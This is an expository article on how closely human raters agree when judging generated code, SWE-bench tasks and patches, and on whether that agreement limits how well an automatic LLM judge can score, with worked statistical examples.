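Someone has to write tests for each task and set up an environment in which the code runs. Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, give this work as one reason why tests would not soon replace other kinds of evaluation. They also point out that tests don't distinguish between better and worse failures. Their example is the request "Get rid of None values in dictionary d", where None is Python's marker for a missing value. One failing answer copies the dictionary and leaves out empty values, but it has an extra closing bracket and would also drop zeros. Another lists all the values, including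 the missing ones. A programmer could repair the first answer in seconds but would throw the second away.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) notes that tests also do not penalise a patch that fixes a bug but duplicates existing logic or makes the program needlessly complex. Researchers have therefore asked people how helpful code is, whether it is correct, how well it reads, and whether they would accept it into a project.

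### Snippets graded from 0 to 4

Evtikhiev and colleagues tested whether BLEU, chrF and four other similarity metrics rank code-generating models in the same order as programmers do. They used two collections of Python tasks. CoNaLa's tasks come from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and most solutions are one line long. The Hearthstone tasks require code that describes a card from the game of that name, and nearly all the solutions have the same structure.

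The graders saw one snippet at a time, without knowing whether a model or a person had written it, and graded its helpfulness from 0 to 4. A 4 meant the snippet solved the problem, and a 3 meant it needed a slight change. A 2 meant it was useful but needed significant changes. A 1 meant it contained something relevant, but writing the solution from scratch would be easier. Irrelevant snippets got a 0.

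Sixteen developers graded CoNaLa snippets, according to the paper's description of its method (the introduction gives 12). They had 2,860 snippets to grade, including 2,360 from five models, and could stop at any time. Each model-written snippet received about 4.5 grades on average. Four people graded all 198 Hearthstone snippets. Two had played the game for at least three years, and the other two had learned the rules from manuals and videos.

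The researchers combined the grades for each snippet into one grade and compared only whole models. Based on research on translation, they thought a stable score for one snippet would need at least 15 grades, so they did not test the metrics on single snippets. On a scale from 0 to 100, the five CoNaLa models averaged between 8.7 and 59.9, and every difference between them was statistically significant. The two Hearthstone models averaged 65.5 and 68.2, too close for the grades to show which was better.

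In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) later used the individual grades to compute Cohen's kappa for pairs of graders, which averaged 0.26 for CoNaLa and 0.31 for Hearthstone. The CoNaLa graders could thus put five models in a clear order even though they often gave the same snippet different grades. Translators similarly can rank systems clearly while often disagreeing about single segments. Zhou and colleagues also analysed 189 patches that developers had rated 0 or 1 for correctness, and found an average kappa of 0.60.

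### Two evaluators with a detailed rubric

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher figures. The study used 50 tasks each in code translation (rewriting a program in another programming language), code generation and code summarisation (describing in words what code does). Three models, drawn at random from a group of twelve, answered each task. Two evaluators scored all 450 answers from 1 to 5.

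Each evaluator first gave the answer two scores, one for how well it met the request and one for a quality of the answer itself, such as whether translated code was readable and followed the conventions of the new language. The rubric described each of the five possible levels for both scores. The evaluators then gave an overall score, which did not have to be the average of the two. They could also see a reference answer.

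| Correlation between the two evaluators' overall scores | Code translation | Code generation | Code summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Kendall | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Wang and colleagues averaged the two overall scores to get the pooled label. They derived preferences from these averages instead of asking the evaluators which of two answers was better. If two answers' averages differed by less than half a point, the pair counted as a tie. They picked this threshold so that about a third of the pairs would tie. The data therefore don't show how often two programmers would prefer the same answer.

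*LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, objects that pooling ratings into a single "gold label" erases legitimate differences of opinion. It also notes that many of the human-rated datasets contain only a few hundred samples. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) proposes reporting a judge's results separately for items on which the raters agreed closely and items on which they didn't.

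### How a kappa of 0.26 and a correlation of 0.80 can both be right

The two figures come from different measures, which could account for the whole gap. Imagine two developers who grade 100 snippets from 0 to 4, each using every grade 20 times. They give the same grade to 40 snippets and differ by exactly one point on the other 60. Chance agreement is 0.20, so plain kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. For Pearson's r, only the size of the differences counts. The grades have a variance of 2 and the average squared difference between the developers is 0.6. Because both developers have the same mean and variance,

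r = 1 − 0.6 / (2 × 2) = 0.85

These developers would look unreliable in one paper and excellent in another. Something similar happens in real data. Zhou and colleagues' automatic judge, SWE-Judge, had an average kappa of only 0.24 with individual CoNaLa graders but a correlation of about 0.7 with their pooled grades. Part of the difference arose because pooling removed some of the noise.

Kappa also depends on the number of labels. If 14 of the 60 one-point differences are between a 2 and a 3, and the researchers merge the grades into "0 to 2" and "3 or 4", the developers agree on 86 of the 100 snippets. Chance agreement is then 0.52, and kappa rises from 0.25 to 0.71 although nobody has changed a grade. The kappa of 0.60 for patches, which were rated either 0 or 1, is therefore weak evidence that programmers agree more about patches than about snippets.

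The choice of raters probably adds to the gap. Evtikhiev and colleagues recruited the CoNaLa graders among their own colleagues and through Twitter. Three had used Python for less than two years and seven for four years or more. Wang and colleagues had only two evaluators and limited the programming languages to those the evaluators knew well. Their correlations describe a single pair, while Zhou and colleagues' kappas are averages over many pairs. Agreement can vary widely from pair to pair, as it did among Freitag and colleagues' translators, so another two evaluators might have agreed noticeably more or less.

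The scales were also worded differently. On the CoNaLa scale, the choice between a 1 and a 2 depends on whether starting from scratch would be easier, which may be true for an expert but not for a beginner. With Wang and colleagues' rubric, both evaluators judged the code itself, using the same reference answer as a standard. A shared reference can also lead two people to make the same mistake, such as marking down a correct solution because it takes a different approach.

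Differences in the range of quality are a less likely explanation. A wide range raises agreement, but the CoNaLa models already ranged from nearly useless to fairly good. However, Wang and colleagues removed tasks that were hard to grade. In their first attempt at code generation, they gave the models only the names of the project functions to use, and the resulting code was so hard to interpret that meaningful scores were almost impossible. They switched to tasks with at most five such functions and added a short description of each. They also replaced summarisation tasks after finding that many of the reference summaries were wrong. The correlation of 0.80 therefore applies to tasks selected partly because people could grade them.

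### Labelling the tasks in SWE-bench

More professional developers have judged benchmark tasks than have graded code. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 Python projects. A model is given an issue and edits the project's code. The edit passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the project's own fix and breaks none of the existing ones. Some of those tests check for things that aren't mentioned in the issue. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, the issue describes an option that the program ignores, but the test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion not given to the model.

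To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience, according to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). They labelled 1,699 tasks for whether the issue description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Labels ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant the task was unusable. Before starting, each developer had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. The developers were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects but had time to get to know them.

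Three developers labelled each task independently. Where they differed, OpenAI kept the most severe label, so one objection was enough to remove a task. It reasoned that a labeller can easily miss a problem, and that losing a good task does less harm than keeping a bad one. Under this rule, 38.3% of tasks failed because of their descriptions and 61.1% because of their tests. Counting other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

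These percentages don't show how often the developers agreed. But *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) later reused the tasks on which all three had agreed that a description or set of tests was usable, or that it wasn't. The split can be calculated from its counts.

| Developers who found the task unusable | Because of the description | Because of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 1,049 tasks | 660 tasks |
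| One or two | 589 tasks | 718 tasks |
| All three | 61 tasks | 321 tasks |
| Agreement between any two developers | 77% | 72% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.41 |

All three developers objected to fewer than one in ten of the descriptions that OpenAI rejected, and to about three in ten of the rejected sets of tests. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) calculated the alpha values from OpenAI's public labels, though one passage gives 0.21 instead of 0.24. Judging from alpha, a majority vote would have rejected roughly 14% of the descriptions and 38% of the sets of tests, far fewer than OpenAI did. The rule for settling disagreements therefore strongly affected how flawed the benchmark appeared.

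The developers agreed more often about descriptions than about tests, but alpha is higher for the tests. Most developers found most descriptions usable, so any two would have agreed on about 70% of them by chance, compared with 52% for the tests. Oliva and colleagues prefer alpha to kappa because they expect it to handle such imbalance, but it has the same weakness as kappa.

Oliva and colleagues also tried to repeat the campaign on another collection of tasks. After a week of practice on OpenAI's published labels, seven software engineering researchers labelled 840 tasks over seven weeks, with two researchers on each task. They met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. Weekly alpha still ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for descriptions and from −0.01 to 0.39 for tests. Agreement on tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the team had discussed in depth beforehand,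 and lowest in a week that included a project whose subject the labellers didn't know well. This suggests that knowing the project helps more than further discussion of the rules.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) applied the same guidelines to seven other programming languages, with different results. Its 68 annotators labelled 2,456 tasks, with two annotators per task. According to the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, they agreed on 83% of the descriptions and 86% of the tests, which corresponds to alphas of about 0.20 and 0.64. Agreement on tests under these guidelines has therefore ranged from chance level to fairly good, while agreement on descriptions has stayed low.

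Narrower questions get much more consistent answers. Before reusing OpenAI's labels, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* had two of its researchers check them for two specific faults: descriptions that relied on an external link for essential information, and tests that required an exact error message the description didn't give. Cohen's kappa between their decisions was 0.93. They discarded 148 of the 660 sets of tests that all three developers had found usable, either because the tests required such a message or because the two researchers could not agree. Three people can therefore agree on a label that breaks their own instructions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* acknowledges that faults remained even in the final 500 tasks.

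Agreement was also moderate when researchers asked what an issue contains instead of whether it contains enough. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two annotators marked each kind of information, such as a summary or the file at fault, in the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They agreed on 78.6% of the characters, and the median kappa across the kinds of information was 0.57. For summaries, which almost every issue has, kappa was close to zero despite 96.6% agreement.

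### Checking whether a patch is correct

People can agree closely about correctness when they have enough evidence and time. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three professionals checked the verdicts of an automatic judge (also named SWE-Judge but unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' program) on 946 pieces of work by coding agents. They had the issue, the project's own fix, the agent's patch and the logs from running it, and completed about one task an hour. A second researcher rechecked 48 cases without seeing the first result and disagreed on one. The sample is small, and much of the work was checking existing verdicts, which is easier than grading from scratch.

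Whether a patch is correct can be a matter of interpretation, even with tests and a reference fix available. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) collected 90 patches for Django, a web framework. All of them passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 60 failed a stricter set of tests, so they were labeled wrong. The researchers then reviewed the labels with the help of language models and changed 11 of the 90. They reclassified eight "wrong" patches as correct, seven of them because the failed test checked a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function. They reclassified three "correct" patches as wrong because each failed to handle an input that the official fix handled.

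These three patches resemble the averaging function that crashes on an empty list. Once a reviewer has found the input that causes the failure, the only question left is whether the code should have handled it. The other eight depend on how much freedom an issue leaves to the programmer, which is harder to settle by running the code. The 12% rate of changes does not apply to patches in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many patches on which two sets of tests disagreed.

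OpenAI combined human and automatic review in a later audit of coding tasks, described in *Separating signal from noise*. Human reviewers were more likely than the AI agents to call a task broken, and often gave several reasons where the agents gave one. In 74% of cases, the humans' judgments overlapped with the kinds of fault the agents had flagged. This time, reviewers passed disagreements on for further review instead of automatically keeping the most severe label.

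### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its main code. They consider style, scope and the project's conventions as well as correctness. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and nearly all of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know which patches were by AI models and which were by humans, and could accept a patch or request changes.

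The maintainers accepted about 68% of the patches that their own projects had already merged, or roughly 32 of 47. With so few patches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. A different maintainer may have made the original decision, so the figure combines disagreement between maintainers, inconsistency in one maintainer's decisions and changes in a project's standards over time.

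The conditions of the review could have raised or lowered the rate. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and saw old versions of the code, which may have made them more cautious. They also had instructions to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier, and they may have recognised some of the merged patches.

The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The previously merged patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. The maintainers therefore thought most of the rejected patches needed only a little more work. A yes-or-no decision turns small differences in standards into disagreement, as does a minimum score for publishing a translation.

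The 68% measures repeatability only for patches that the projects had once accepted. A maintainer who accepted everything would have scored 100%, and METR had no comparable set of patches that the projects had once rejected. Each patch also had only one reviewer, so nobody can compute kappa from these reviews or tell how often two maintainers would agree. This was true even in scikit-learn, which had two maintainers in the study.

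METR uses the figure to correct for noise. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, METR divides by 0.68 and reports 50%. The correction assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a patch that the project would have merged but never accept one that it would have turned down. If they accepted 10% of the unsuitable patches, the share of suitable ones, g, would follow from

0.68g + 0.10(1 − g) = 0.34

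which gives 41% instead of 50%. Even with METR's more generous correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate from the tests on average. Inconsistent maintainers cannot explain a gap that large. Their reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the issue.

### Agreement by question

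The table groups the results by what people had to decide. Readability appears only as part of overall quality, because Wang and colleagues report correlations only for the overall score. Separate figures for readability might well be lower. Oliva and colleagues cite Börstler and colleagues, who found that developers often disagree about what makes code good.

| Question | Measure | Result | Source |
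|---|---|---|---|
| How helpful is this snippet, from 0 to 4? | Cohen's kappa, average over pairs | 0.26 to 0.31 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Is this patch correct, 0 or 1? | Cohen's kappa, average over pairs | 0.60 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Is this verdict on the code right, given logs and a reference fix? | Percent agreement with a second check | 98% (47 of 48) | *SWE-Cycle* |
| How good is this code overall, including readability, from 1 to 5? | Pearson correlation | 0.80 to 0.86 | Wang and colleagues |
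| Is the issue description clear enough? | Percent agreement between two labellers | 77% to 83% | *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* |
| Is the issue description clear enough? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.20 to 0.46 | Oliva and colleagues; *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* |
| Would the tests accept valid solutions? | Percent agreement between two labellers | 72% to 86% | *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* |
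| Would the tests accept valid solutions? | Krippendorff's alpha | −0.01 to 0.64 | Oliva and colleagues; *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* |
| Would you merge this patch, which the project once merged? | Acceptance rate | 68% | METR |

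## Whether human agreement limits how well a judge can score

In WMT's 2025 campaign, two annotators' scores for English-to-Japanese translations correlated at only 0.28. An automatic judge that correlated at 0.40 with one of those annotators could be mediocre or close to the best possible. As a rule of thumb, many researchers treat the annotators' agreement with one another as the highest score a judge can reach.

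### The ceiling argument

The reasoning behind the rule runs as follows:

1. A judge's task is to predict human ratings.
2. People match one another's ratings only to some degree, A.
3. No judge can match people better than people match one another.
4. Therefore nobody can improve a judge that has reached A, at least as measured on these ratings.

*Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that state the rule, some by prominent researchers. None cites a source for it, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one.

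The rule that human agreement limits scores has affected how researchers spend money. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a collection of human ratings of word similarity. Its creators gathered new ratings partly because programs had reached the level of human agreement on the older collections, which seemed unable to measure further progress. If human agreement is not a limit, the older ratings could still have separated better programs from worse ones.

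A judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with one another. Suppose annotators label translations acceptable or unacceptable, and for every translation 80% of qualified annotators would give one verdict and 20% the other. Two randomly chosen annotators would both give the majority verdict 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both give the minority verdict 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority verdict would agree with a random annotator 80% of the time. If the majority accepts half of the translations, Cohen's kappa is 0.36 between two annotators and 0.60 between the judge and an annotator.

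A judge that always gives the majority verdict can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, even if it knows no more about translation than they do. Each annotator departs from the majority on one translation in five. Two annotators can disagree because either one departs, but the judge and an annotator disagree only when the annotator does. Human disagreement still limits any judge here to 80% agreement, because the judge can't tell from a translation which annotators will dissent, and giving the minority verdict on any item would lower its expected agreement.

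### Programs that outperform their annotators

Boguslav and Cohen used the search service to look for published systems that had scored above the agreement between their own annotators. They found 20 such systems in six papers, four of them on biomedical text. The median agreement between annotators was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.836.

These figures don't show how often programs score above human agreement, because the service searched for counterexamples and left out papers that had none. Some of the comparisons may also mix measures, since researchers often compare a program's F1 with the annotators' kappa. Boguslav and Cohen defend this comparison for tasks such as marking names in a text, where chance agreement is almost zero and the two measures nearly coincide. Their defence does not cover tasks with a few fixed labels, where chance agreement is much higher.

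Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results are not just chance, because system performance rises with human agreement, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. This is weak evidence, since selecting cases in which one number exceeds another creates a correlation by itself. If someone draws pairs of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps only the pairs in which the second is larger, the remaining pairs have a correlation of 0.5.

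Simulations give a clearer answer because researchers can set how the annotators behave. In the simplest one by Richie and colleagues, each item was a single number, and annotators were more likely to label higher numbers 1 rather than 0. Two annotators applied this rule independently, each labelling half of 1,000 training items. The researchers fitted a logistic regression (a simple statistical model for predicting labels) to their combined labels. They then compared the model and both annotators on 100 new items, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

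The regression model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58. The kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. The model always gave the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. The highest expected kappa for any program, calculated from the rule the annotators followed, was also about 0.35. The model had therefore practically reached the true limit, which was about twice the kappa between annotators.

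Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds, changed how consistently each annotator decided, let the annotators use a second piece of information that the model lacked, and in some runs made the model choose labels at random according to its estimated probabilities. The model still outperformed human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations of these conditions. In all eight exceptions the model lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of them it also chose at random.

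The model's lead grew when the annotators used different thresholds. When one was lenient and the other strict, the model learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other. The model also led under the conditions Richie and colleagues consider realistic, in which the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked a little of the information they had.

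Real judges can have both of the handicaps that made the simulated model lose. A judge that receives only the sentence "Können Sie mir die Datei schicken?" lacks the thread that led the strict translator to object to *Sie*. A language model whose scores vary from one run to the next adds its own noise, although averaging several runs removes much of it.

Human agreement still helps predict how well a model will score. In the simplest simulation, the model tended to score higher in runs where the annotators happened to agree more, with a correlation of 0.48. Richie and colleagues suspect that this pattern, together with decades of programs too crude to match their annotators, made agreement look like an upper limit on a model's score.

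### The limit that does hold

An item's expected rating is the average it would receive from a very large number of annotators like those on the panel. A perfect judge would give every item its expected rating. The correlation ceiling is the correlation between these expected ratings and the panel's actual ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling for collections of subjective ratings, such as scores for speech recordings. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) reaches the same result for tests of audio and video quality.

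Let V be the variance of the expected ratings across items, and N the average variance of one annotator's ratings around the expected rating. A panel of k annotators averages its ratings. If their errors are independent, the noise in the average has a variance of N/k, so the variance of the panel's ratings is V + N/k. The noise is unrelated to the expected rating, so the covariance between the perfect scores and the panel's ratings is simply V. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

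ceiling = V / √(V × (V + N/k)) = √(V / (V + N/k))

The fraction under the last root is the panel's reliability, the share of the variance in its ratings that a similar panel would reproduce. The correlation ceiling is therefore the square root of reliability.

No program whose only input is the items can correlate with the panel's ratings more strongly than the expected ratings do, and that correlation is the ceiling. The program's scores are uncorrelated with the noise in the panel's ratings, so their correlation with the panel's ratings equals their correlation with the expected ratings multiplied by the ceiling. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, this product cannot exceed the ceiling.

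Two similar panels correlate at their reliability, not its square root, because both sets of ratings contain noise. For two single annotators, this correlation is r = V / (V + N), the same formula that explains why annotators seem less reliable when all the systems are good. A perfect judge's correlation with one annotator is √r, which is higher than r unless r is 0 or 1. For English to Japanese, this ceiling is √0.28, or about 0.53. The imaginary judge that correlates at 0.40 with one annotator would therefore correlate at 0.40 / √0.28, or about 0.76, with the expected scores.

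The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of a panel of k annotators from the correlation r between two single annotators:

Rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For example, if r is 0.49, a panel of three has a reliability of 1.47 / 1.98 = 0.74. The ceiling is √0.49 = 0.70 against one annotator and √0.74 = 0.86 against the panel's mean. An annotator outside the panel correlates with its mean at √(0.49 × 0.74) = 0.60.

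| Compared with the ratings on the right | One annotator | Mean of three annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Mean of three other annotators | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Perfect judge | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Suppose a judge correlates at 0.60 with the mean of the three annotators' ratings. An outside annotator would also get 0.60, so the judge is about as good as one typical annotator. Its score is higher than the 0.49 correlation between two annotators because the mean of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. Exceeding 0.49 therefore doesn't show that the judge has surpassed the limit or solved the task, and 0.60 is well short of the maximum for this target, 0.86. Dividing 0.60 by 0.86 gives the judge's correlation with the expected ratings, 0.70, so it accounts for only about half of their variance.

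A larger panel makes it easier to distinguish an excellent judge from a typical annotator. Against the mean of ten annotators, the perfect judge in this example reaches 0.95, but an outside annotator reaches only 0.67 and could never exceed 0.70, no matter how large the panel. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between two models, using distributions fitted to real ratings. For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few for a reliable comparison, and for a fixed budget it could be better to collect more ratings on fewer items. For ranking translation systems, however, Riley and colleagues found that it worked best to collect one annotation each for many documents.

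Noise in the ratings also limits how small a judge's error in points can be. According to Pieper and Voran, even a perfect judge has a mean squared error equal to the average variance of individual ratings divided by the number of annotators. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's averages of ten scores have a standard error of about five points, so a perfect judge would typically differ from them by about that much.

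### A ceiling calculated from real ratings

Researchers can use Cumlin's method to estimate the ceiling from a single panel's ratings. They calculate the variance of the items' average ratings and subtract the part due to noise, which they estimate from the spread of ratings within each item. The method allows for some items causing more disagreement or having more ratings than others. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each, but many translation and code datasets have fewer.

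Cumlin applied the method to DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of speech recordings. The test set had 2,500 recordings with five ratings each. The last column shows the program's correlation divided by the ceiling.

| Recordings | Program's correlation with the ratings | Correlation ceiling | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% |
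| Limited to part of the frequency range | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% |
| Distorted in bursts | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% |

The ceiling is lower for clean recordings than for the whole set, perhaps because clean recordings, like translations by strong systems, differ less in quality. But the program's correlation fell much further than the ceiling did, so human disagreement explains only part of its poor results on clean recordings and on those with bursts of distortion. Without the ceiling, a developer could wrongly attribute the whole drop to the program or to the raters.

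### What the ceiling assumes

The formula requires annotators' errors on each item to be independent. If annotators discuss items or see each other's scores, their errors become similar, their scores for each item vary less, and the calculated ceiling is too high. Wang and colleagues' two evaluators shared reference answers, which could have a similar effect.

Cumlin checked the formula by splitting the raters in each of four datasets in half and comparing the correlation between the halves with the square of the ceiling calculated from one half. These two values were, respectively, 0.801 and 0.798 for one set of speech recordings, 0.728 and 0.734 for films, 0.502 and 0.499 for music, and 0.297 and 0.258 for another set of speech recordings. The formula is therefore accurate enough to use, though not exact.

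Cumlin also reports that the covariance between the two halves' errors was below 10⁻¹⁸. Noisy ratings would almost never produce a value so close to zero, so it is probably a result of the calculation method and not evidence that the errors are independent. Comparing the halves also cannot detect an error that all raters share, because the error appears in both halves. A shared error becomes part of the expected rating, so a judge that avoids it scores lower.

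The ceiling also applies only to annotators like those on the panel. Crowd workers who prefer literal translations will, on average, rate the same translation differently from professionals, so a ceiling calculated from the crowd's scores doesn't limit how well a judge can match professionals.

A judge can exceed the limit if it has information about the people who rated the items. Suppose that different annotators rate different translations, and that 49% of the variance in their scores comes from the translations' expected ratings, 21% from differences in annotators' severity, and 30% from other noise. A judge given only the translation can reach a correlation of at most √0.49 = 0.70 with single ratings. A judge also given the severity of each translation's annotator can predict 70% of the variance and reach √0.70 = 0.84, even though it is no better at recognising good translations.

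Developers can give a judge such information without meaning to. If they train it on earlier ratings by the same people, and a strict rater always rates the medical texts, the judge can learn to lower its scores for medical texts. Training on the test ratings would let it learn even their random errors. A judge can also exceed the ceiling by chance on a small test set, since both the ceiling and the judge's correlation are estimates.

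### Comparing a judge with one annotator

A ceiling shows how much a judge's score could still improve. To find out whether the judge can replace a human annotator, a team needs the held-out human baseline. Researchers leave one annotator out, pool the others' ratings, and measure how well the left-out annotator and the judge each match the pooled label. They then repeat this for every other annotator.

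Excluding an annotator's own ratings from the mean makes a large difference. In the example with three annotators and r = 0.49, one annotator correlates at 0.57 with the mean of the other two, but at 0.81 with the mean of all three, which includes their own ratings. A judge as good as a typical annotator would seem far worse if researchers compared its score with 0.81. The judge must also be scored against the same two annotators as the person, since a mean of three would be slightly easier to match.

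Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the baseline into a statistical test. For each item, they measure how far the held-out annotator and the judge are from the remaining annotators. With labels they use the share of annotators who gave the same label, and with scores the root mean squared difference. Suppose three reviewers give the averaging function a 5, a 4 and a 2, and the judge gives it a 4:

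| Held-out reviewer's score | Other reviewers' scores | Reviewer's distance | Judge's distance | At least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 and 2 | 2.24 | 1.41 | Judge |
| 4 | 5 and 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Both |
| 2 | 5 and 4 | 2.55 | 0.71 | Judge |

The researchers calculate how often, across all items, the judge was at least as close as the held-out annotator, and how often the annotator was at least as close as the judge, so ties count for both. They then test whether the judge's share exceeds the annotator's share minus a tolerance, which allows for the judge being cheaper and faster. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators after correcting for the number of tests. The procedure needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

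Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal judge under this test gives the panel's majority verdict when annotators assign labels and the panel's mean when they assign scores, so it is never further from the remaining annotators than the held-out annotator is. A judge that perfectly imitated one competent person, including that person's occasional mistakes, would do worse.

Whether a judge passes depends heavily on the tolerance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts are the most expensive to employ. With a tolerance of 0.2 and enough items, a judge can pass even if it is at least as close as an expert on only 60% of items and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 75%. When Calderon and colleagues tested four language models at different tolerances, the models passed on nearly every dataset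 at values above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one at values below 0.05. A pass therefore means that the judge is an acceptable substitute at the chosen tolerance, though it may still be somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 on ten datasets, none of them about translation or code. On nine, at least one model passed with some prompting method. However, a judge can pass without distinguishing good outputs from bad. In one collection of summaries, people gave 89% the top score for consistency with the source text. Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed for consistency, although its scores over all aspects of quality correlated at only 0.12 with people's. The stronger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

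The original test works only if the same annotators rate many of the same items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement, so the test can be used when many people each rate a few items. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replace one of the three with the judge's rating. The judge passes if they can be statistically confident that the replacement raises disagreement, defined as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, by less than 10%. For example, if three people have an alpha of 0.70, the panel that includes the judge must stay above 0.67. Each item still needs at least three human ratings, which rules out most of WMT's data.

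Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step prompts, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. In 49 of the 71 passes, the panel agreed more closely with the model than it had with three people, which shouldn't happen if the ceiling argument is right.

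For one collection of restaurant reviews, alpha was 0.72 among people and 0.79 for most panels of two people and a model. Two of the three pairs in such a panel include the model, so the model must have agreed with individual people at roughly 0.82. This is close to 0.85 (√0.72), which would be the ceiling for a correlation. On other tasks, the models fell far below human agreement. For a dataset about loneliness, alpha was 0.90 with three people but at most 0.61 with a model on the panel.

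One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, also had correct answers, and people were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This supports the test for tasks with one clear answer, but is weaker evidence for it on matters of taste.

Passing the test is weak evidence of a judge's quality when the human raters barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the human raters fell below 0.1, because replacing one noisy rating with another changes almost nothing. They recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and some of Oliva and colleagues' weekly batches of labels fell below that.

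For labels with a single correct answer, one can also show that a judge is better than the average annotator even when the correct answers are unknown. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that the annotators' average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, provided that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. With many annotators and 68% agreement, their average accuracy is at most 82%, which fits the example in which 80% gave the majority verdict. With only three annotators, the bound rises to 89%, because the strict version of the formula also includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves.

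The judge's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the pooled label if, wherever that label is wrong, the judge is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. A judge that matches the pooled label 92% of the time would then be more accurate than the average of three annotators who agree 68% of the time, if the test set is large enough to rule out luck. But the condition fails when a judge has learned the annotators' mistakes. Xu and colleagues also assume that there is only one correct answer, which is false if the instructions allow both *Sie* and *du*.

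### Why the limit is higher for whole systems

When developers compare whole systems, they average the ratings of many outputs, and most of the noise disappears. Suppose that the true average scores of several translation systems have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that single ratings vary around their system's average with a standard deviation of 25 points, partly because some sentences turn out better than others and partly because annotators disagree. With n independent ratings per system, the reliability of the averages is

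R = 9 / (9 + 625/n)

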